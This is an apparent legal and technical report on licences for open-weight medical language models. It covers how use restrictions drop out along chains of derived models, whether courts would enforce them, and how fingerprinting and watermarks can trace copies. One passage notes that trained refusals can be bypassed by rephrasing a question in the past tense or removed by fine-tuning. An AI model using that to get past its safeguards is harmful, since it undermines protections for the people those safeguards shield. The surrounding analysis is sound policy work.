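| MedReason-8B | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Apache 2.0 | None on the card |

A hospital developer who read only MedReason-8B's label would conclude that the hospital could use the model for anything, including diagnosis, and sell a product based on it, as long as the hospital kept the licence text and notices. The developer would have no reason to look up Meta's terms and would not learn that the Shenzhen team considered its model unsuitable for clinics.

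Leaving out Meta's terms is mainly a legal problem. The Santa Cruz group cannot give away rights that belong to Meta, so the hospital could breach Meta's licence without knowing it. But Meta's ban on unlicensed practice would not stop a licensed doctor from using the model. The Shenzhen team's statement matters more to patients, and a flow-down clause could not have preserved it, because the team never put it in a licence. The statement was in the team's paper, but the team left it off its own model card before anyone else had worked on the model.

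### How often licences change between models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used metadata on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to link models to the ones they were made from. In 14.98% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences. To find the direction of change, they arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data. About 84% of the changes ran from an earlier licence in this order to a later one. The licences for Llama 3.1 and for Gemma, Google's general-purpose family, came at the start. When the child of a Gemma model had a different licence, that licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

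Laufer and colleagues call this drift towards permissive licences counter-intuitive and note that it may breach the parent model's licence terms. They suggest that market pressure and developers' habits favour openness and outweigh the threat of enforcement.

The 15% rate probably understates the problem for restricted models. It covers parents under every licence, including Apache and MIT, which are the most common on the platform and impose no use restrictions that a child could drop. It also depends on developers declaring the base model, so MedReason-8B, which has no base-model tag, would probably not appear among the pairs. However, some licence changes are legitimate, for instance when the parent's terms allow the child's developer to choose new terms.

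### How often applications drop the terms

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into the software that uses them. They gathered metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code and kept only files that loaded the model, which left about 136,000 projects. They then scanned the projects' licence and notice files and compared them with the models' licences.

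Jewitt and colleagues could classify both licences in 362,424 links between a model and a project, and the licences conflicted in 128,568 of these links (35.5%). One project can account for several links. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, the category that includes use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that also had an AI-specific licence.

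Not all of these conflicts are breaches. Many programmers share only code, which downloads the model from Hugging Face when somebody runs it, and they may license that code freely. The Llama 3.1 licence must be supplied with products that "contain" the model, and such a project arguably contains only the model's name. A start-up that installs a triage tool on a hospital's computers with the weights included could not make this argument.

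The result also depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues treat AI licences as requiring applications to include the original terms, even if their own code has a different licence. The rate for the same stage fell to 3.2% when they used a compatibility table from the EU instead, and to 1.1% with one from earlier research. Those tables handle use restrictions poorly, so their figures are probably too low. The 0.4% figure is more useful to a developer of restricted models, because it means people who check a project's licence files will hardly ever find the model's terms there.

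### A worked example over two steps

Suppose that 1,000 developers each fine-tune a restricted medical model, and that someone builds one application on each of the results. No audit has measured both steps for medical models, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

- 15% of the fine-tuned models lose the restrictions. This is the rate at which Laufer and colleagues found any change of licence.
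- 35.5% of the applications built on the remaining models lose them. This is the conflict rate that Jewitt and colleagues found.
- Nobody restores a restriction once it is lost.

Of 1,000 models, 85% (850) still carry the restrictions after fine-tuning. After the second step, 64.5% of those 850, or about 548 applications, still carry them. The other 452 or so applications have lost the restrictions, although most developers at each step kept them.

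Both rates include models that had permissive licences from the start. If the second step instead uses the 0.4% retention rate for AI-specific licences, only 850 × 0.004 ≈ 3 applications keep the restrictions. That figure is too low if some developers tell users about the terms outside their licence files. But even under the higher estimate, almost half the applications lack the restrictions, and the app a patient uses may well be more than two steps from the original model.

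### Missing licence texts and notices

Many developers also neglect the simplest duty, which is to copy the licence file. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined datasets, models and applications labelled with one of three permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licences allow nearly everything but require people who redistribute the work to keep the licence text and copyright notices. The researchers traced 28,724 chains from a dataset through a model to an application in which all three items had such a label. They then used a scanner to check each item's files for a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence's wording.

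| Item | Number examined | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 36 (3.5%) | 23 (2.3%) |
| Models | 4,077 | 171 (4.2%) | 132 (3.2%) |
| Applications | 16,408 | 15,081 (91.9%) | 12,172 (74.2%) |

The difference between models and applications probably comes from the customs of the platforms that host them. Programmers customarily add a licence file to a project on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they usually only enter the licence as a label in the model card's header. Large organisations do no better, as only seven of 462 items from 15 prominent ones had both the licence text and a notice.

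Jewitt and colleagues then took the few models that had both and checked whether applications kept the notice. Applications kept it in 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%). Some of the other applications may only fetch the model and so have nothing to attach a notice to.

This audit left out licences with use restrictions, so it does not measure how often those get lost. It does show that a developer cannot rely much on recipients to copy a document. A label such as "apache-2.0" at least identifies a standard text that anyone can look up. If the hospital laboratory writes its own clause and the text goes missing, the next user will learn almost nothing from a label reading "other".

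### Better metadata and model cards

A standard entry in each model's metadata could name the base model, every licence that applies and any restriction on clinical use. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing software components, have extensions for AI models that can record this. According to Chae and colleagues, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek already releases its distilled models under both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. The Shenzhen team could likewise have listed both the Apache and Llama licences.

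Jewitt and colleagues (2026) found that only 29.6% of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 declared a base model, and only 7.1% declared their training datasets. Some of the others have no base model to declare, but every model has training data. When that data is undeclared, nobody can tell whether a model was trained on MedGemma's outputs and so falls under Google's terms.

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list the upstream models and synthetic data behind a model, explain where its safety training came from and report how it behaved in tests. This would help a hospital that reads the card, but information tends to get lost as successive developers adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain wording that suggests software wrote them. Derivatives'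 cards will probably omit a warning that appears in the eighth paragraph of the laboratory's card, so the laboratory should also put it in the first line and in the metadata.

### Automated licence checking

Software can compare the licences in a chain and flag conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) built a prototype, LicenseRec, which stores the duties and prohibitions in almost 200 licence clauses. It reports a conflict when one licence requires something that another forbids. It then looks for a licence that satisfies all the upstream licences and suggests it to the developer.

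The prototype found at least one compatible type of licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, though nobody changed the projects' actual licences. In the remaining 13.6%, or roughly 17,500 links, no change of licence would help. For example, a developer who has built a commercial product on a non-commercial model has to find another model.

LicenseRec also relies on licence labels being correct. If a hospital put MedReason-8B, which is labelled Apache 2.0, into an application under the same licence, the tool would report no conflict. It would miss Meta's terms, which come from the model two steps earlier in the chain, and the restriction in the appendix to the HuatuoGPT-o1 paper. A developer of a medical product therefore still has to check each model's card, licence and paper by hand, back to the first model.

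Licence checking does not reveal how people use a model, either. A start-up could choose a compatible licence and still offer an untested symptom checker. Finding such uses requires other methods, which a later section describes.

### A flow-down clause for the laboratory

The laboratory's draft clause already forbids certain uses of "any model derived from it", but it does not oblige anyone to tell the next recipient. The laboratory could add:

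> If you share the model or a derived model, or let others use it online, you must:
>
> 1. include the use restrictions above, word for word, in a licence or contract with each recipient;
> 2. require recipients to do the same if they share it further;
> 3. give each recipient a copy of this licence; and
> 4. name this model and this licence in the first line of your model card and in its metadata.
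>
> A derived model is any modified version of this model, or any model trained on its outputs to do the same tasks. The outputs are not derived models.

The words "to do the same tasks" are meant to be easier to apply than Google's "perform similarly". They would not cover a program that only flags missing blood thinners, because it does not write summaries. The laboratory might accept that, since such a program is easier to test.

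The clause requires the restrictions to be repeated word for word because a paraphrase can easily omit an exception. The exception for authorised products is therefore passed on with the ban. A start-up that obtains approval for a derived triage tool can sell it without asking the laboratory to lift any restriction.

Before using this clause, the laboratory has to check the licence of the general-purpose model it started from. If that was a Llama model, the release must also include Meta's licence and notice, and the new model's name must begin with "Llama". If it was a model under the Apache licence, the laboratory may add its own restrictions to its modified version but must keep the Apache text and notices. Anyone can still use the unrestricted original.

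## Judging whether a court would enforce the terms

Suppose a start-up builds a symptom checker on the hospital laboratory's model and ignores a letter asking it to stop. The laboratory could sue for copyright infringement, breach of contract or both. Courts have decided many cases about software licences and website terms, but none seems to have ruled yet on a use restriction attached to published weights.

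*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines both claims under US law and concludes that many restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, found that no developer had ever asked a court for damages or for an order to stop a forbidden use, even when the breach was obvious. The licence for Stable Diffusion forbids harassment, yet its developers did not sue the people who used it to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue website operators over such images in 2024.

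No developer appears to have sued over open-weight terms in 2026 either. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* says that the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file from a model built on DeepSeek V3 before launching it in March 2026. The deletion broke one of the licence's few conditions, but the dispute does not appear to have reached court.

Even large companies with clear evidence have first tried responses other than a lawsuit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of breaching its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three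 companies now share information to detect such copying. All these complaints concern hosted access, where a company can at least close an account.

### Whether copyright protects the weights

A claimant would prefer to rely on copyright, which also applies to people who never accepted the terms. US copyright protects only what a human author created. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably don't qualify because an automated process sets their values. The laboratory chose the training notes and settings, but nobody decided that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI system to someone instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too.

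Their second argument is that weights are functional. The Copyright Act does not protect procedures, processes or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

The best reply is that copyright already protects object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which people cannot read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

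The laboratory could look for copyright in other parts of the release:

- **The training collection.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material. A hospital that picked its notes and guidelines by hand has a better claim than a company that scraped the web. But the protection covers the selection, and the weights will rarely resemble it closely enough to count as a copy.
- **Memorised text.** The laboratory could argue that the weights contain documents it owns. Henderson and Lemley expect AI companies to avoid this argument because it would help the authors who are suing them. A hospital has a stronger reason to avoid it, since it would be telling a court that it had published its patients' notes.
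- **The software that runs the model.** Programmers wrote this code, so copyright probably protects it. The licence generator from McDuff and colleagues lets developers license source code as well as the model. But a user can usually run the same weights with different software and never copy the laboratory's.

Henderson and Lemley are predicting what courts will do, and a court could still find enough human choice in a carefully trained model for copyright to apply. Meta has already acted as though it owned copyright in Llama's weights by sending takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies, but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. The laboratory can reasonably use its licence to claim copyright in the weights, but it should not depend on that claim.

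### What the open-source cases establish

Contractor and colleagues proposed licences as an enforceable alternative to ethical guidelines. According to *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, they listed enforcement among the open problems but still concluded that licensing can be effective. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* also names enforcement as an issue that the new licences raise.

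The main American precedent for enforcing such terms is Jacobsen v. Katzer. Robert Jacobsen led volunteers who wrote free software for model railways. A company copied some of their files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and the notices that the licence required. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that these requirements were conditions of the permission to copy. The company could therefore be liable for copyright infringement, even though Jacobsen charged nothing for the software.

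Human programmers wrote Jacobsen's files, so nobody doubted that copyright could protect them. Henderson and Lemley point out that an open-source licence relies on the threat of withdrawing permission to copy. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, users don't need that permission, and the threat has no force.

Even if copyright protects the weights, breaking a medical restriction may not infringe it. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), another appeals court considered the terms of the game World of Warcraft, which banned programs that play on a user's behalf. The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The ban on automated play had no such connection, so it was only a contractual promise. A court could also treat a ban on using a model to advise patients as only a contractual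 promise.

Unlike the restrictions on use, the flow-down clause sets conditions on distributing copies. If copyright protects the weights, the laboratory would have a stronger infringement claim against someone who reposts the model without the licence terms than against someone who uses it to advise patients.

Henderson and Lemley cite earlier criticism of the RAIL approach that questioned whether responsible-use terms are enforceable in law or in practice, including a 2023 post by the lawyer Kate Downing, *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. The doubts about copyright still leave a case for licences, but they mean that most of the restrictions will have to be enforced as contract terms.

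### Whether clicking or downloading makes a contract

A contract requires agreement, and to decide whether users agreed, US courts look at how a website presented its terms. Henderson and Lemley describe three arrangements that the federal appeals court for the western states distinguished in 2025. Terms that users must click to accept ("clickwrap") are enforceable, while terms that are only posted somewhere on the site ("browsewrap") are not. An arrangement in which a notice beside a button states that anyone who continues accepts the terms ("sign-in wrap") falls in between.

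A gate like MedGemma's is clickwrap, while an ungated model page with a licence file among the weights looks more like browsewrap. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), users had clicked a button to download free software, and the terms were visible only if they scrolled further down the page. The court held that the users had not agreed to the terms.

Users who know the terms are less able to argue that they never agreed to them. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), a website showed its terms after every query, and the court enforced them against a company that kept taking its data. In 2017 a federal court in California allowed Artifex, a software company, to sue Hancom for breach of an open-source licence. Hancom had not signed the licence, but it had said publicly that it used the software under it. A start-up whose documentation names the laboratory's licence would therefore find it hard to deny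 that it had agreed.

The gate also needs to identify the right party. A username shows that somebody clicked, but the laboratory may have to prove that the person was acting for the start-up. It could ask downloaders to name their employer and confirm that they are authorised to accept the terms on its behalf. It should record the date and the exact version of the terms with each answer.

### When US copyright law overrides the contract

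In the United States, contract law is mostly state law, while copyright law is federal. Federal law can displace state law (preemption), so a start-up that had clicked to accept the terms could argue that copyright law prevents the laboratory from enforcing them.

The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the state-law claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. They disagree on whether a contractual promise counts as such an element. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the buyer of a telephone directory on CD-ROM had broken a term against commercial use. Although the listings may have had no copyright, the appeals court in Chicago enforced the term because a contract binds only those who make it. Many courts follow this decision.

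The appeals court in New York takes a stricter view. The website Genius published song lyrics whose copyright belonged to others, and its terms forbade copying. Genius sued Google for breaching these terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2022 the court held that copyright law displaced the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

A developer cannot avoid preemption by conceding that its weights have no copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that the Copyright Act usually displaces state-law claims over the general kinds of work it covers, even if a particular work is unprotected. Otherwise a company could use a contract to regain control over material that Congress deliberately left free.

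Copyright law can also preempt a contract when enforcing it would frustrate the law's purposes. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, used this reasoning against the social network X. X did not own its users' posts but relied on its terms to stop the company Bright Data from collecting them. Alsup objected that X was imposing a private copyright system on hundreds of millions of people. He distinguished this from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties, and said that state laws with other aims, such as privacy, should survive preemption. The decision does not bind other courts, but Henderson and Lemley think its reasoning could be decisive for AI terms if other courts adopt it.

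The outcome depends on what the term forbids and where the case is heard. The table gives Henderson and Lemley's predictions.

| Term | Courts that follow ProCD | The New York appeals court | Courts that follow Alsup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | May enforce it, though competition law is a further obstacle | Probably displaced | Probably displaced |
| No commercial use | Almost certainly enforce it against an express preemption challenge | Displaced if the forbidden use amounts to copying unprotected material | At risk, because a wish to be paid counted against X |
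| No harmful use | More likely to enforce it, because it concerns use and not copying | Uncertain; the purpose of the use may be an extra element | Uncertain, though public policy favours enforcement |

Henderson and Lemley treat non-commercial terms separately because these terms resemble a demand for payment, which courts often enforce. But they also exclude competitors no matter how much they offer to pay, whereas a developer that only wanted money could charge a fee. The laboratory's clause avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether anyone pays.

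A court is more likely to enforce medical restrictions than most other restrictions. Henderson and Lemley give a ban on unauthorised professional advice as an example of a term that a court may see as protecting public safety. They expect courts to be most willing to enforce highly specific terms that have little to do with copying. But they call blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis "arguably socially harmful". A judge who took public policy into account would probably prefer the laboratory's clause, which exempts authorised products, to BLOOM's ban on all medical advice.

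The laboratory could improve its chances by naming the courts that will hear disputes. If it has a genuine connection with Illinois, for example, it could choose the federal courts there, which must follow ProCD. American courts usually respect such a choice when both parties are businesses, but it binds only people who agreed to the terms.

### People who got the model from someone else

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a start-up that downloads a copy reposted without the terms is not bound by them. The flow-down clause gives the laboratory a claim against whoever accepted the terms and then reposted the weights, but it does not make the start-up a party to the contract.

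Property law sometimes lets restrictions on an object bind whoever acquires it later, and some courts have accepted such restrictions on software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will help AI developers, because courts dislike these restrictions and there may be no property right in the weights to which they could attach.

The position is even clearer for outputs, such as the MedGemma summaries that a hospital published in the previous section's example. Google's definition of a derivative model covers an imitation trained on those summaries, but Google would probably have no claim against a developer who never accepted its terms. It would also struggle to sue the hospital, because the terms don't treat outputs as derivatives.

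A developer might have a claim if the first user and the third party had planned the breach together. For example, a company might ask a researcher to obtain the weights so that the company could avoid the access restrictions. The developer could argue that the two had acted together, but it would need evidence of the plan.

### Why computer-misuse law helps little

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Nobody needs to bypass a lock to use weights that a developer has published. The laboratory might argue that the model's trained refusals are a lock, and that a user who removes them by fine-tuning has bypassed it. Henderson and Lemley reject this argument because refusals are too fragile. Users can get past some of them just by rephrasing a question in the past tense. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that avoiding such safeguards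 is not circumvention under the Act.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, does not cover ordinary breaches of terms. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had searched a number-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Someone who lawfully downloads the laboratory's weights and then uses them to advise patients is in the same position. The law would apply more readily to someone who broke into the laboratory's server to take an unreleased version.

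Other claims are no stronger. In California, a claim for interference with another person's computer requires damage to that computer, and the start-up runs the model on its own computers. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner keeps it secret, and the laboratory has published the weights.

### What a court could award

Even if the laboratory proves a breach of contract, it may recover very little. Damages for breach compensate the claimant's own loss, and the laboratory gave the model away. If the symptom checker misses a heart attack, the patient suffers the injury, and the laboratory cannot claim for it. Artifex was in a stronger position because it also sold commercial licences and could point to the price Hancom had not paid.

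The laboratory might show some losses of its own, such as staff time spent answering worried patients. The contract could also set damages in advance, for example $10,000 for each month that a forbidden product stays on sale. US courts enforce such a term if the loss is hard to measure and the figure is a reasonable estimate, but not if the figure is a penalty. The laboratory should therefore record how it reached the figure. Each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, so the contract should also allow the winner to recover legal costs.

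Copyright offers more, because a court can award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, if the laboratory registered the work before the infringement began. The laboratory would still have to persuade the court that it owned copyright in something the start-up had copied.

The laboratory mainly wants a court order to stop the prohibited use. US courts generally ask whether the claimant faces harm that money cannot repair, how an order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public. The danger to patients is a strong argument that an order would serve the public, but the laboratory must also show harm to itself, such as damage to its reputation. After Jacobsen won his appeal, the lower court refused him a preliminary order because he had not produced evidence of actual harm. The case later settled, with a payment of $100,000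 and an agreement to stop using the files.

Many disputes never reach a court. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may obey terms that may be unenforceable to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts that courts would not enforce. Both effects support Mitchell's argument that a credible threat can deter careless users.

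The same effects can deter people who are trying to help. Henderson and Lemley note that the policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research. A researcher may give up a study of whether fine-tuning makes a medical model dangerous, while the billing firm carries on. The laboratory should therefore state that it permits safety testing, including attempts to remove the model's refusals.

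### How the EU and Germany differ

Copyright in weights is doubtful in Europe as well. EU law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about protection in the EU and Canada. The EU also has a right protecting databases that took substantial investment, which the United States lacks. But a database must consist of independent items that a user can retrieve individually. A single weight means nothing without the others, so the right fits a collection of training notes much better than a model.

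A claimant with a contract may do better in the EU. Ryanair required visitors to its website to tick a box accepting terms that forbade the automated collection of flight data. PR Aviation collected the data anyway for its price-comparison site. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data, EU database law did not stop Ryanair from limiting its use by contract. This is nearly the opposite of the result in the Genius case. National law can still limit such terms. German courts, for example, interpret unclear standard terms against whoever wrote them and disregard surprising ones, even between businesses. The unclear "and" in BLOOM's medical clause could therefore count against the developer.

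German courts are also willing to order people to stop breaching a licence. In 2004 the Munich Regional Court enforced the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, against Sitecom, a company that had distributed software without following the licence's terms. A party that disobeys such an order can face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. As in Jacobsen's case, though, human programmers had written the software.

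In November 2025 the same Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that the weights therefore contained copies of them. The songwriters already owned copyright in the lyrics, so the court only had to decide whether OpenAI had copied them, not whether the weights themselves have copyright. A hard disk can also contain a copy of a song without making the person who filled it the author of everything on it. The reasoning helps anyone who owns text that a model has memorised, but it does not give the developer rights in the weights as a whole.

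### What California requires of licences

California's AI Transparency Act makes one kind of licence term compulsory. Large providers of generative AI must put a hidden marker in the content their systems produce, and if they license a system to someone else, they must "require by contract" that the licensee keep the system able to add the marker. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start date from January to August 2026.

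The Act does not affect the hospital laboratory. It covers systems with more than a million monthly users, and the markers apply to images, video and audio, not text. It also sets no rules on medical use, so it would not make a ban on patient advice easier to enforce.

For the providers it covers, the Act solves part of the problem. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so public lawyers can ask a court to enforce it without proving copyright or loss. A term that state law requires for the public's benefit also looks less like an attempt to create private copyright, although federal law can displace a state statute too. But the duty falls on a "licensee", and someone who used an unlabelled copy could argue that they never took a licence. Revocation is also weak against people who keep copies on their own computers. Henderson and Lemley conclude that providers have little incentive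 to do more than include the required words.

They would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. A law against selling unapproved symptom checkers applies to every seller, regardless of which model the seller used or how it got the weights. The laboratory can report breaches of such a law.

### Three defendants

The laboratory's prospects depend more on how a defendant got the model than on how much harm the defendant did.

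The first defendant is a company that offered the model to patients as a symptom checker after an employee clicked through the laboratory's gate. The laboratory has a record of the employee's name, the company and the terms, so it can probably prove a contract. In a court that follows ProCD, it would have a good chance of defeating the preemption argument. In New York the result would be uncertain. The laboratory would recover little money unless the contract set a reasonable sum in advance, but it might obtain an order to stop the company's use of the model as a symptom checker.

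The company would probably also dispute what the terms mean, as two legal technology firms are doing in a current case. According to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database*, Fastcase licensed its case-law database to Alexi and says the agreement allowed only internal research. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports that Alexi denied any breach and said the parties never meant to rule out its generative AI product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued in November 2025. The firms disagree about which uses the contract allowed, although neither doubts that it existed. The laboratory's clause expressly names advice to patients, which leaves the company less room for this argument.

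The second defendant is a start-up that downloaded a copy labelled Apache 2.0 from another account. It never saw the laboratory's terms, so it has no contract with the laboratory. A letter explaining the mistake would not create one, because the start-up does not have to accept the terms. The laboratory could succeed only if a court found copyright in the weights and treated the use restriction as a condition of the licence. In that case the false label would be no defence to infringement, although it could reduce the damages.

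The laboratory could sue whoever removed the terms, if that person had accepted them, but this would not take the start-up's symptom checker off the market. A polite letter to the start-up may achieve more than suing either party. The start-up may not know that the laboratory tested the model only on summaries that doctors read, and it has reason to worry about injured patients and device regulators. If the start-up wants the next version of the model, the laboratory can make it accept the terms first.

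The third defendant is an anonymous website, apparently run from another country, that sells diagnoses from the model. The laboratory does not know whether the operator clicked through the gate under a false name or got a copy elsewhere. It could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a web host or payment company to identify the operator. If they had only a false name, the laboratory might still win by default because nobody would contest the claim. But a US judgment has no automatic effect abroad, and if a foreign court refused to enforce it, the website could stay online even after the laboratory had spent more on lawyers than on training the model.

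## Finding breaches and responding to them

Suppose a pharmacy chain downloads the hospital laboratory's model, fine-tunes it on medicine leaflets and runs it on its own server as an unsupervised chatbot for customers. The laboratory's clause forbids this, but the laboratory may never find out, because it cannot see the conversations and customers see only a chat window with the pharmacy's logo.

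McDuff and colleagues (2025) argue that tools for tracking adherence to use restrictions are "severely lacking". People who monitor open-source software rely on automatic code scanners, manual code reviews and reports from the community. A scanner can find a program that loads a restricted model, but it is less good at showing what the program does with it, because a note summariser and a pharmacy chatbot can load the same model with the same line of code. Universities and small organisations may also lack the staff to look for breaches. McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums for reporting violations, and hope that technical methods for tracing models will help in time.

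They did not test any monitoring tools, but other evidence supports their concern. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied web applications that advertise chat without safety filters, and found that 52 of them used a total of 98 open-weight models without such safeguards. Twenty-five of the models had licences that barred commercial use, and 25 of the applications used them commercially anyway. This shows that firms break licence terms on public websites, although services of this kind are probably less careful about licences than a pharmacy would be, and the terms they broke had nothing to do with medicine.

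### Public claims, repository pages and complaints

The pharmacy's own website is probably the best evidence of what the chatbot is for. If the site invites customers to ask whether they can take two medicines together, the chatbot is advising the public. App-store descriptions, press releases and job advertisements can also show how it is used. The laboratory can set up a free web alert for its model's name, but this finds only firms that mention the model.

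To find copies and derivatives, the laboratory can search Hugging Face for models that declare its model as their base, and GitHub for code that names it. People often leave the name out, and then neither search finds their work. If someone has reposted the files unchanged, the laboratory can prove it with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents.

Complaints are the most likely source of evidence about harm. But customers who get a dangerous answer will complain to the pharmacy, because they have never heard of the laboratory. The pharmacy's employees and suppliers are more likely to know which model the chatbot uses. The laboratory should put a reporting address in the licence and model card, and ask anyone reporting a problem for the date, the exact question and the full reply.

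### Identifying a model by its fingerprint

A fingerprint is a test that links a suspect model to the original. Some fingerprints use features the model already has, while others use a secret response that the developer plants before release. (Usage varies: *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) calls planted signals watermarks.)

The test is easiest when the laboratory can examine both sets of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared 21 open-weight models in 210 pairs and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. The tests still worked when one of the models had gone through long fine-tuning. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods of this kind, designed for text models, were much less able to identify models that also read images. The pharmacy has not published its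 weights, so the laboratory would need the pharmacy's cooperation or a court order to examine them.

With only a chat window, the laboratory can compare answers. Correct medical answers prove little, because unrelated models know the same facts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, instead send both models random fragments of text that have no obvious continuation. They record the first token each model produces and calculate the share of prompts on which the two agree:

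μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) ÷ (number of prompts)

The laboratory calculates the share of prompts on which the suspect model agrees with the original, then calculates the same share for several unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees on 600 of 1,000 prompts, the laboratory needs to compare that figure with the closest control, which might agree on 400. A statistical test checks whether the suspect's lead over every control is too large to be due to chance.

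On more than 600 small models, with at most 4 billion weights each, the method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Heavy fine-tuning can hide which model another was derived from, and Nikolić and colleagues did not design the test to catch deliberately disguised models. A pharmacy chatbot may also add hidden instructions to every question, or refuse to continue random text.

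The laboratory started from a public model, so a pharmacy that fine-tuned the same public model would have a chatbot that resembles the laboratory's model without being derived from the laboratory's model. The laboratory should therefore include the public model, and other medical versions of it, among the controls.

The developer could get stronger evidence from its training records. Language models memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models share an origin. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each training example, then checks whether later examples tend to score higher. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no such trend. Kuditipudi and colleagues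 tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. For all but six, the chance that an unrelated model would show so strong a trend was around 1 in 100 million or less.

This test needs no change to the model, but the laboratory must have shuffled its training data and recorded the order. The test also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which a chatbot rarely displays, or estimates of them from its replies. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens of the suspect's text, but the developer must repeat the last part of training on reshuffled data. The main experiments used the training order of base models, so the laboratory should first try the method on fine-tuned copies of its own model. It should use the published articles from its training data as test examples. It must not send ward notes to the pharmacy's chatbot, because that would disclose patient records.

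A planted fingerprint is simpler to check. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains a model to give specific inaccurate answers to 1,024 general questions. The developer later asks a suspect model those questions and counts the matches. The developer of a medical model should choose questions unrelated to medicine, since a patient might ask a medical one and get the planted wrong answer.

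*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) fingerprints a model by planting a distinctive way of answering within one subject area. Its test recognised the marked models in all 57 trials, including those where the models had been fine-tuned or otherwise modified, and did not wrongly match any of three unmarked models. Three is too few to establish that false matches are rare. Even if the true rate of false matches were 63%, a test of three unmarked models would produce none about 5% of the time. Before accusing a pharmacy, the laboratory should try its own fingerprint on dozens of unrelated models.

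### Looking for a watermark in the replies

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model writes. In a common scheme, a secret key selects a "green list" of tokens at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens. This works on a hosted service, but someone who has the weights can run them with software that leaves out the green list. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build the pattern into the weights.

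Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested five watermarks of this kind on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked passages. The detectors recognised 81–99% of passages from the unaltered marked models, but only 10–29% after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text. Compressing the models had little effect on detection.

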